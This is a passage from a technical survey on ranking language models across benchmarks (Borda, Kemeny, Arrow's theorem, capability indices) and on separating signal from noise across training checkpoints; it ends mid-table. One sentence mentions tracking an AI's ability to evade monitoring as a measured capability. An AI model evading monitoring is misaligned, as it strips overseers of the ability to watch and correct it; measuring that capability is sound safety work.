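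The Kemeny order is the one that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of models, added up over all tasks. Without ties, it is also the order with the highest average tau with the task rankings. Colombo and colleagues favour it because of a theorem by Young and Levenglick. Among rules that treat all tasks alike and all models alike, only Kemeny's has both of these properties:

- If two sets of tasks separately produce the same order, the combined set produces it too.
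- A model that beats every other model on a majority of tasks comes first.

The difficulty is computing it. Ten models have 3.6 million possible orders and twenty have more than 10¹⁸, and no known shortcut works in every case. Colombo and colleagues therefore use the Borda count as an approximation in their experiments, although it lacks the second property. A case with five tasks shows this:

| Model | Rank on tasks 1 to 3 | Rank on tasks 4 and 5 | Total |
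|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 13 |

Model A beats models B and C on the same three of five tasks, so it comes first in the Kemeny order. The Borda count puts B first, because B is second on those three tasks and first on the other two.

Model C, the weakest of the three, causes the difference. Without it, A's ranks add up to 7 and B's to 8, so A comes first by Borda count too. C never beats B, but it beats A on two tasks and pushes A down a place on each. Adding a weak model therefore reverses the order of two better ones. A model that came last on every task could not do this, because it would leave the other models' ranks unchanged.

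On real benchmarks, the choice between mean and Borda count tends to matter less than these examples suggest. Colombo and colleagues compared the two rules on three collections of language tasks. Tau between the two rankings was 0.92 on GLUE (105 systems), 0.91 on SuperGLUE (24 systems) and 0.82 on XTREME (15 systems). The same system came first under both rules on all three benchmarks, but there were larger differences lower in the rankings. The system ranked third on XTREME by mean score was sixth by Borda count.

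The team also argues that rank-based rules are more robust. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the systems on some of the tasks. Ranking by the mean put more than three-quarters of the pairs of systems in the wrong order once they had reversed two to five tasks, depending on the setting. With a Borda count applied first within tasks and then across them, they had to reverse ten or eleven tasks to get the same result. But the reversed tasks also had wider gaps between systems than the intact ones, and a mean is weakest under that condition. The simulation therefore shows that a mean is vulnerable to a bad task with widely spread scores, but it is less informative about bad tasks in general.

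### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

A developer could avoid the influence of third models by comparing each pair separately and preferring the model that wins more tasks. This is pairwise majority. It may not produce an order at all:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three models can each rank first on one of three tasks and still have no overall winner. If A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3, then whichever model the developer picks, another beats it on two of the three tasks. The Borda count gives a three-way tie, and three orders tie for the Kemeny order.

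In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such cycles in published HELM results, using metrics in place of tasks. On questions of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. They also found cases in 44 subjects where adding one model flipped a Borda result. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the team added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every model already in the pool. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5.

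Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections in 1950, shows that no cleverer way of combining rankings can remove all of these problems. For benchmarks, tasks take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. With at least three models and at least two tasks, no rule that uses only the tasks' rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
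- **Ordering:** the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single task whose preference for one model over another always prevails.

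| Rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Ordering |
| Number of first places | Independence and weak Pareto |
| Borda count, mean win rate | Independence |
| Kemeny order | Independence |
| One chosen task | Non-dictatorship |

Counting first places violates weak Pareto because two models that never come first are tied, even if one beats the other on every task. The Kemeny order violates independence only when majorities form a cycle. Suppose two tasks rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B on four of the seven tasks, but the Kemeny order is B, C, A because reversing that narrow majority creates the fewest disagreements with the task rankings. Removing C moves A ahead of B.

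The theorem does not cover the mean score, because the mean depends on the sizes of the gaps between models' scores. If the scales are fixed, a third model's scores never affect the order of two others under the mean. But the developer has to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another.

The choice between scores and ranks also affects how easily a developer can game a benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's data as a form of vote manipulation. If scores are averaged, training on a task's data helps a model even when it already ranks first on that task, whereas if ranks are combined, it helps only when the model overtakes another on that task.

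A developer can still choose between just two runs, because two models cannot form a cycle and the theorem does not apply. The developer must then decide, as with X and Y, whether to count the size of the leads.

### When the impossibility disappears

Universal domain is a strong requirement, because real tasks do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which ensures that pairwise majority voting produces a ranking without cycles and meets Arrow's other requirements.

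Rankings are **single-peaked** if the models can be arranged along a line so that each ranking has its top position at one point and places models lower the further they are from that point in either direction. For instance, if the models are arranged from small to large, a ranking by speed might peak at the small end and a ranking by accuracy near the large end. With three models, the condition means that at least one of them never comes last. The cycle doesn't meet this condition, because each model comes last once.

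Rankings are **group-separable** if every set of three or more models can be divided into two groups so that each ranking puts one group entirely above the other. The rankings may disagree about which group is better.

**Rankings that nearly agree.** Any two of the rankings differ on at most one pair of models.

The first two conditions also require an odd number of rankings, because an even number can produce tied majorities. The rankings for HELM's subject on human ageing are single-peaked. Accuracy ranked the newer GPT-4 first, the older GPT-4 second and GPT-3.5 third, and speed gave the reverse order. Brevity ranked the older GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 third. Each metric ranked a different model first, but the older GPT-4 never came last, and it beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

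Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on the 57 subjects. Majorities formed a complete order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. For 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics, at least one of the conditions held on every subject.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because the conditions are most likely to hold when the choice of rule matters least. Combining three accuracy metrics always produced an order, but the accuracy metrics in HELM differ mainly in how strictly they match the wording of an answer, so there was little disagreement to resolve. Combining one accuracy metric with two efficiency metrics produced an order 81% of the time. Most of the sets also contained only three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often.

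These conditions are also stricter than necessary. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for general machine learning, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 produced a complete order by majority. On another 21, one model beat all the others, although there was a cycle among the rest. Testing the majorities directly is therefore simpler. If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. The developer can then choose from the group based on what matters most for the application.

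### Diverse tasks and a stable order

A developer can avoid most conflicts by choosing tasks that rank models similarly, but then the extra tasks add little information. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this trade-off on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They define diversity as one minus Kendall's W, so it is 0 when all tasks give the same ranking.

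For benchmarks that average scores, they tested stability by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score towards the guessing score and shrinks the gaps between models, without changing their expected order on that task. Randomising half the answers on the third task would cut Y's lead there from 20 points to 10, which ties X and Y overall. Randomising more would put X ahead. This changes the overall order in the same way as giving the task a lower weight.

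Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of noise levels across tasks that changed each ranking most. The noise left as little as 1% of a task's answers intact. The table gives three of the results, showing the largest move as a share of the largest possible move.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
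| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since changing the weights can reverse two models only if at least one task disagrees with their overall order. If all the tasks agree, the ranking cannot change. The experiment also estimated how much the order can change on real benchmarks, and found that it can change a great deal.

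These figures describe the worst case, however, and keeping only 1% of a task's answers nearly removes the task. When at least half of each task's answers were left intact, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, though one model still moved by 45% of the maximum possible distance. The test also covered only the leaderboard's top 100 models, which are closer together than the models in the whole pool.

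For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models that would change the order of the top ones when added. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. Some lists contained only about five models, because the image-generation benchmarks had 26 models each. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61.

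Moderate changes to the weights can have much smaller effects. Chen and Hayretci (2026), in *FLAVOURBENCH*, tested 27 models on 534 cooking tasks of three kinds: substituting ingredients, pairing them, and choosing them under dietary limits. They recalculated the ranking under all 696 whole-percentage weightings that gave each kind between 20% and 50% of the total. Each of these rankings had a rho of at least 0.980 with the equally weighted ranking.

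The lead did switch between Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the weights changed. With equal weights they scored 65.1 and 65.0, a gap so small that almost any change could reverse it. Sampling error alone would often do so. When Chen and Hayretci drew random subsets of 270 tasks, the original leader stayed first in only 46% of them. The broad order on FlavourBench therefore does not depend on moderate choices of weight, but first place is very weak evidence of which model is best.

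Developers can also compare competing training runs under several reasonable weightings, which takes little extra work. If one run leads under all of them, the choice of weights does not matter. If different weightings put different runs first, the developer has to decide which tasks matter more, ideally before seeing the results.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Rules based on ranks cannot show progress over time. In any pool without ties, the average win rate is 50% however good the models are, and a model's win rate falls as stronger models are added. A mean score can rise, but only until the tasks are saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the tasks no longer separate them. Replacing saturated tasks with harder ones lowers every model's mean, so the new means cannot be compared with earlier ones.

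Latent-ability models deal with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the equation

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. For illustration, take the published capabilities of GPT-4o (1.77) and GPT-5 (2.65) and three benchmarks, the last two of them invented:

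| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 85% | 93% | 8 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 33% | 88% | 54 |
| Hard | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2 |

The difference in capability is 0.88 in every row, but only the medium benchmark shows it clearly.

Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Suppose P scored 50% on an easy benchmark, Q scored 50% on a hard one, and a third model scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the 88% puts the third model 2 units above the easy benchmark. Its 50% puts it level with the hard benchmark, which is therefore 2 units more difficult than the easy one. Q is also level with the hard benchmark and P with the easy one, so Q is 2 units more capable than P.

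Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together from 1,324 scores, which cover only 19% of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that minimise the squared errors of the predicted scores plus a small penalty on large values. The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the team fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so a capability of 2 is not twice a capability of 1.

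The method still depends on a choice of weights. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, the benchmark counts roughly double. The result also depends on which scores are available. Ho and colleagues took some scores from outside sources that used different set-ups for different models, and developers may prefer to publish results that favour them. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them.

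A single number cannot show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better than predicted from that number on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The predictions were still fairly good overall, explaining an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

### Following capability over time

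Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that set a new record when they came out. That yearly rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within roughly 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress.

The trend also seems to have become steeper. In the best fit with a single change of slope, the slope increased from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. However, the detection method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none, so Ho and colleagues treat the result as a reason to investigate further.

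The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, in different units, as the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth on this index, too, nearly doubled from April 2024. This is not independent confirmation, because the method is the same and the data overlap. METR's time-horizon measurements, which estimate how long a task AI can complete, are better evidence. They show a similar acceleration, though it was smaller (40%) and came in October 2024. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. With this much uncertainty, the index is useful for following the field over years but will rarely separate two neighbouring checkpoints.

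Anthropic has its own version. A set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces it to the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and explains that it combines internal and external benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the index values of seven models, which Ho and colleagues also rated:

| Model | Ho and colleagues | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.51 | 149 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 142.5 |
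| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 ("3.6") | 1.97 | 133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 127 |

The two indices rank these models in the same order, and a linear conversion of about 30 index points per unit matches their scores to within 2 points. Anthropic's internal benchmarks evidently made little difference for these models. The indices use the same method and probably share many public benchmarks, so they would also share most errors.

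The values come from an argument about how to track AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning. The three Claude models in the table had nearly the same loss, according to oaoage, but their index values differ by up to 10 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against about 0.902, but scored 12 points lower on the index.

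Developers can still use loss to monitor pretraining, because reinforcement learning has not yet begun. But loss does not account for the effects of reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap when comparing finished models. Anthropic proposes tracking several measures side by side, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

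## Telling progress from noise in a training run

When a checkpoint scores a point lower than the previous one during a training run, the developer has to decide whether the model has lost a skill or the drop is just noise. The same question arises when one of two competing runs leads the other by a point.

### How much scores fluctuate

In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked scores on nine kinds of task during the pretraining of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores generally rose over the long run, but in every category except translation they also fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next until the end of training. The largest model would also answer a single question correctly, get it wrong at the next checkpoint, and answer it correctly again later.

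To compare the models, the team used mean total variation, the average size of the change between neighbouring checkpoints. If L_t is the score at checkpoint *t* and there are *m* checkpoints,

MTV = Σ |L_(t+1) − L_t| / (*m* − 1).

Larger models did not have consistently lower values over the last fifth of training. The measure mixes progress with noise, because a score that rises half a point at every checkpoint gets the same value as one that alternates up and down by half a point. But progress is slow late in training, so most of the variation there is probably noise.

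A second run with the same settings would not end with exactly the same scores either. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order. They changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights, so any difference between the models is due to chance. They saved 21 checkpoints of each model. The table gives the models' average final score, the standard deviation between seeds (averaged over the checkpoints) and monotonicity, here the tau between the order of the checkpoints and the order of their scores.

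| Benchmark | Questions | Chance | Final score | Deviation between seeds | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 10,042 | 25 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 25 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 50 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 0.56 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| MMLU, usual form | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
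| MMLU, cloze form | 14,042 | 25 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

The standard deviation of the gap between two runs is √2 times that of a single run. On ARC Challenge it is 1.1 points, so a lead of less than about 2.2 points could easily come from the seed alone. On HellaSwag the corresponding figure is 0.6 points.

In the usual form of MMLU, a model must give the letter of the right answer, and these models still scored at chance level after 210 billion tokens of training. The cloze form compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer. The same models improved steadily when scored this way.

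### Four criteria for a useful score

Some tasks evidently track progress in training much better than others, and a developer would like to know which ones before the run starts. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) needed such tasks to build a collection of web text in over 1,000 languages. They compared ways of cleaning the text by training small models on each version, so the tasks had to show differences between these models early in training. They defined four criteria for choosing tasks and measured them on models with 1.46 billion parameters in nine languages.

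**Monotonicity** is Spearman's rho between the order of the checkpoints and their scores, averaged over the models. FineWeb2 requires at least 0.5. A model that scores 30, 32, 31, 34 and 35 at five checkpoints has one small reversal and a rho of 0.9.

A developer using this criterion can mistake a real loss of skill for noise. If French is removed from the training data halfway through, French scores might run 40, 42, 44, 46, 43, 40.5, 38. Rho is then −0.21, and discarding tasks with low monotonicity would remove the only one that showed the damage. It is safer to choose tasks using earlier, healthy runs and then keep them.

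**Separation from chance** compares the best model's lead over guessing with the noise at the end of training:

(best final score − chance score) / σ_end ≥ 3,

where σ_end is the standard deviation between models that differ in their seeds, and in some cases in the random sample of text they trained on, averaged over the last five checkpoints. A task can pass without measuring any skill. If 30% of the correct answers on a four-option test happen to be C, models that always answer C score 5 points above chance with no variation at all. A task can also fail while the models are learning, because the right answer may be gaining probability for a long time before it becomes the top choice.

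**Ranking consistency** is the average tau between the rankings of several models at consecutive checkpoints. Penedo and colleagues calculated it only for the second half of training because the order was very unstable in the first half. They could not find a reliable threshold and used it only for observation. Two of the Arabic tasks they kept had values of 0.11 and 0.13, so the order of the models changed almost at random from one checkpoint to the next.

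One reason for the lack of a threshold may be that a low value is sometimes correct. If two datasets are equally good, the models trained on them should keep changing places. A high value can also mislead. Suppose there are five models, and between each checkpoint and the next, two neighbours in the ranking that have not swapped before change places. Tau between consecutive checkpoints is always 0.8, so ranking consistency is 0.8, but after ten swaps the order has reversed.

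Penedo and colleagues define the **signal-to-noise ratio** as the average score of models trained with different seeds divided by the standard deviation of their scores, averaged over the checkpoints. They require a ratio of at least 20, but exempt tasks with generated answers, which are noisier. The ratio can be high even if a task doesn't separate good models from bad ones, because it uses the average score, and guessing alone provides 25 points on a four-option test. Madaan and colleagues used a similar ratio and got 348 for MMLU when they scored it by probability instead of accuracy. This was nearly as high as the 382 for ARC Challenge, although the models were at chance on MMLU.

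Penedo and colleagues kept 84 of the 197 tasks they tested. They applied the thresholds with some flexibility, since they kept the Chinese part of AGIEval, which has a monotonicity of 0.46.

Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) applied the same four ideas to Finnish in *FIN-bench-v2*, using models with 2.15 billion parameters, and did set a threshold of 0.7 for ranking consistency. They take a value near 1 as proof that the early order lasts, but the slow reversal above is a counterexample. Their rule for separation from chance requires the larger of zero and the best model's lead over chance to be at least zero, so no task can fail it. This does little harm, because their signal-to-noise ratio subtracts the chance score first and so also tests for separation from chance.

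Their screening removed GSM8K, MMLU and XL-Sum, a news summarisation task. Adding up to five solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only about 5%, which was not enough for these tasks to pass. Maynez and colleagues had hoped to monitor training with tasks like XL-Sum, but XL-Sum was not usable for this at this model size.

### The ratio that predicts decisions

These criteria describe how a score behaves, but a developer mainly wants to make the right choice. Heineman and colleagues tested which property of a benchmark is associated with high decision accuracy. They used small models to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion parameters. Both sets of models came from DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 datasets.

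They measure signal by how far apart the models are, and noise by how much one model's score varies over its last *n* checkpoints:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of the models,

noise = standard deviation of the last *n* scores / their average.

If five models score 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38, the signal is the range divided by the mean, 8/34, or 0.24. If the last five checkpoints of one model score 34, 35, 33, 34 and 34, the noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean, 0.71/34, or 0.021. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 11. In the experiments, the team averaged the noise over all the small models.

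The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy (R = 0.79), but neither did alone. Both matter because on HellaSwag, for example, each model's scores barely fluctuate, but different models' scores are also close together. On ARC Challenge the models are further apart, but the scores of a single 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints.

The noise measure requires no extra training because the developer already has the checkpoints. To check whether it also reflects other sources of randomness, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Across benchmarks, variation between the last checkpoints accounted for 82% of the variance in noise from the initial weights and 86% in noise from data order.

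The signal measure is cruder, because it depends only on the best and worst models. One terrible dataset among the 25 would produce a high signal even if the other 24 were tied. The team chose this measure from about 20 measures of spread because it gave the highest correlation, so 0.79 may be slightly too high, though many of the others gave similar results.

Noise also limits how accurately a large model's score can be forecast, because a prediction cannot reliably come closer to the final score than that score's own fluctuation. In one experiment, predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from smaller models had larger errors on benchmarks where the large model's own score fluctuated more (R = 0.65).

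### Dropping noisy subtasks

Developers can try to raise a test's signal-to-noise ratio by keeping only its best subtasks. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects of MMLU by this ratio and added them to a new test one at a time, starting with the highest. With only 16 subjects, decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the full test. On AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, using six subtasks gave a gain of 5 points. A smaller test can therefore be better for comparing models, even though it has more sampling error.

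Both gains compare the full test with a favourable subset out of many, so a developer should expect somewhat smaller gains on new models. The shorter test also covers less, so it will not show damage to a model's knowledge of law if law was one of the noisy subjects removed.

The team suggests that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about seven there, since MMLU has 57 subjects.

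### Averaging over checkpoints

Developers usually compare runs by their final checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last several checkpoints instead. Using models with 60 million parameters to predict the order of the 1-billion-parameter models on the average of 30 tasks, they obtained these results with bits per byte as the metric:

| Scores averaged over checkpoints | Decision accuracy |
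|---|---|
| None, final checkpoints only | 68.9% |
| Small models | 70.7% |
| Large models | 69.5% |
| Both | 71.3% |

The full gain of 2.4 points amounts to about seven of the 300 pairs. According to the paper's text, decision accuracy improved on all but two tasks, but in its table, accuracy fell slightly on five tasks when both sides were averaged. The largest drop was on SocialIQA, from 79.9% to 79.0%.

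Averaging also helps a developer who wants to stop the weaker of two runs early. For this, the team used an exponential moving average, which updates a smoothed score S at each checkpoint:

S_new = *a* × latest score + (1 − *a*) × S_old,

with *a* between 0 and 1. At almost any point in training, the smoothed scores predicted the final order better than single checkpoints did.

Averaging scores over recent checkpoints makes real changes slower to show. If a fault cuts a score from 60 to 50 between two checkpoints, the average of the last five falls to 58, then 56, and reaches 50 only at the fifth checkpoint after the fault. A developer should therefore also watch the raw scores, and treat a sudden large drop as a reason to retest the checkpoint.

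Another method averages the models themselves. Each weight in the merged model is the mean of that weight in the last N checkpoints:

θ_merged = (θ_T + θ_(T−1) + … + θ_(T−N+1)) / N.

The developer tests the merged model but continues training from the latest ordinary checkpoint, so merging doesn't affect the run. Nishida and colleagues argue that merging steadies the score. If the checkpoints are close enough together, the merged model's score is roughly the average of their scores, and a moving average cannot have a higher mean total variation than the original series. They tested windows of 2 to 20 checkpoints. Over the last fifth of training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.477 overall with a standard deviation of 0.006, while one of the merged versions scored 0.483 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

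The merged model scored higher than the unmerged one, even though an average that includes older checkpoints should lag slightly behind a rising score. Merging evidently improves the model as well as steadying its score, so developers should not compare a merged model from one run with an unmerged one from another.

For multiple-choice tasks, the team also had the checkpoints vote on each answer. This made scores steadier too, but every checkpoint in the window has to answer every question. The paper treats the expected score of a majority vote as equal to the average score of the checkpoints voting, which is not generally true. For example, if three checkpoints are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time.

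*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested merging on 14 benchmarks. With four checkpoints per merge, monotonicity (again measured by tau) rose on 13 of the 14, sometimes sharply. On RACE, a reading test, it rose from 0.24 to 0.75. Part of this increase is automatic, because two consecutive merged models share three of their four checkpoints and so can't differ much.

The exception was MMLU, where monotonicity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Larger windows gave mixed results. Merging eight checkpoints lowered monotonicity from 0.22 to 0.16 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and merging 12 lowered it from 0.45 to 0.39 on HumanEval. Most values for windows of 12 are exact multiples of 1/18, which suggests that they come from only nine merged models, too few for changes of this size to mean much.

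In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) used averages of this kind to test whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves later pretraining. They scored each run every 1,000 steps and averaged the gain over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000. They called a gain stable if its average exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints.

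With six independent measurements, a gain that barely met this rule would be 2.45 standard errors above zero, slightly below the 2.57 that the usual 5% test requires. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The rule also ignores the effect of the random seed, which influences every checkpoint of a run alike. The team repeated one comparison with three seeds but ran most configurations only once.

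### Bits per byte as a training signal

Averaging cannot help much when a task gives almost no signal, as with hard mathematics problems that a small model never solves. Accuracy stays at zero until the correct answer becomes the model's first choice, but bits per byte can show progress earlier. Here, testers calculate it from the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, given the question, instead of the probability of a whole text.

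If the correct answer to a question is "1984", which is four bytes long, bits per byte falls from 2.5 to 1.7 to 0.8 as the model's probability for that answer rises from 0.1% to 1% to 10%. Accuracy on the question may stay at zero throughout if another answer remains more likely.

Heineman and colleagues compared bits per byte with each benchmark's usual metric, this time using models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. The ratios in the table are for the larger models.

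| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP | 68.3% | 95.3% | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% | 21.0 | 64.6 |
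| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% | 10.0 | 31.5 |

Switching from the usual metric to bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, the usual metric did no better than chance, and bits per byte made the benchmark usable. Decision accuracy on PIQA fell by about two pairs in 300, even though the signal-to-noise ratio doubled. On ARC Easy, the ratio tripled but decision accuracy did not improve. The ratio is a good guide to decision accuracy across benchmarks, but raising it on a particular benchmark does not guarantee better decisions.

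Bits per byte also made scores easier to forecast on 73% of the benchmarks, but it made forecasts much less accurate on some others. The error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, a quiz.

Decision accuracy applies the same metric to the small and the large models, so the 76.7% for GSM8K means only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. A developer who wants to know which dataset will produce the model that solves the most problems needs further evidence that models which assign higher probability to correct solutions are also better at writing them.

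Madaan and colleagues had already recommended probability-based metrics in 2024 because these raised their version of the signal-to-noise ratio on every benchmark they compared. Monotonicity also improved on most benchmarks, but it fell from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K and from 0.37 to 0.29 on AGIEval.

### The early-training competition

Another weakness of bits per byte is that it leaves out the wrong answers. As a model learns the style of textbooks, it may give more probability to all four options of a science question. Its bits per byte will then improve even if it is no better at telling the right answer from the wrong ones.

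A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 produced evidence on this point. As TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) recounts, teams had to design science tests that give a useful signal in the first 200 billion tokens of training. The organisers provided checkpoints of six models, in three sizes from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with a deep and a wide version of each. Of 128 registered teams, 12 made a valid submission. The scoring formula was

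0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance.

Signal quality is higher for curves that rise steadily and smoothly. Ranking consistency is the share of later checkpoints, up to 1 trillion tokens, at which the deep and wide versions are in the same order as they were, on average, between 100 and 200 billion tokens. Scientific compliance is the average lead of a model trained on scientific text over one trained only on web text.

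Two of the three winning teams used metrics that compare the right answer with the wrong ones. Noor's confidence margin is

log P(correct answer) − log P(most likely wrong answer),

and Morai subtracted the average over all the wrong answers instead. General familiarity with the style raises both terms and largely cancels out. The third team, Shaikespear, tried a metric based only on the probability of the correct answer, much like bits per byte. On MMLU-Pro it did worse than plain accuracy, with a total of 0.63 against 0.75 and a signal quality of 0.82 against 0.93. TII concludes that confidence-based metrics consistently beat accuracy, but Shaikespear's result suggests that this holds only for those that take the wrong answers into account.

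Totals for different metrics are not strictly comparable, because scientific compliance is a difference in raw scores and doubling a metric's scale would double this part of the total. Noor and Morai also kept only questions on which the models had gained confidence during training, which partly guarantees a rising curve. The organisers withheld some checkpoints to limit this kind of overfitting.

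Ranking consistency, the part closest to a developer's decision, made up only a tenth of the total score. With two models per size, a test that ordered them at random would get about half of that tenth. On ARC Easy and the cloze form of MMLU, most pairs of models stayed in the same order from 200 billion tokens to 1 trillion.

### Several attempts at each problem

For mathematics and programming, there is another way to detect weak ability without looking at probabilities: give the model several attempts. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

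pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Testers usually estimate it from *n* attempts, of which *c* are correct. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*,

estimated pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Wang and colleagues combined merged checkpoints, which are meant to reduce noise from training, with pass@16, which is meant to reduce noise from testing. They called the combination MaP. The table shows the average monotonicity on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks for three of their own models.

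| Method | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
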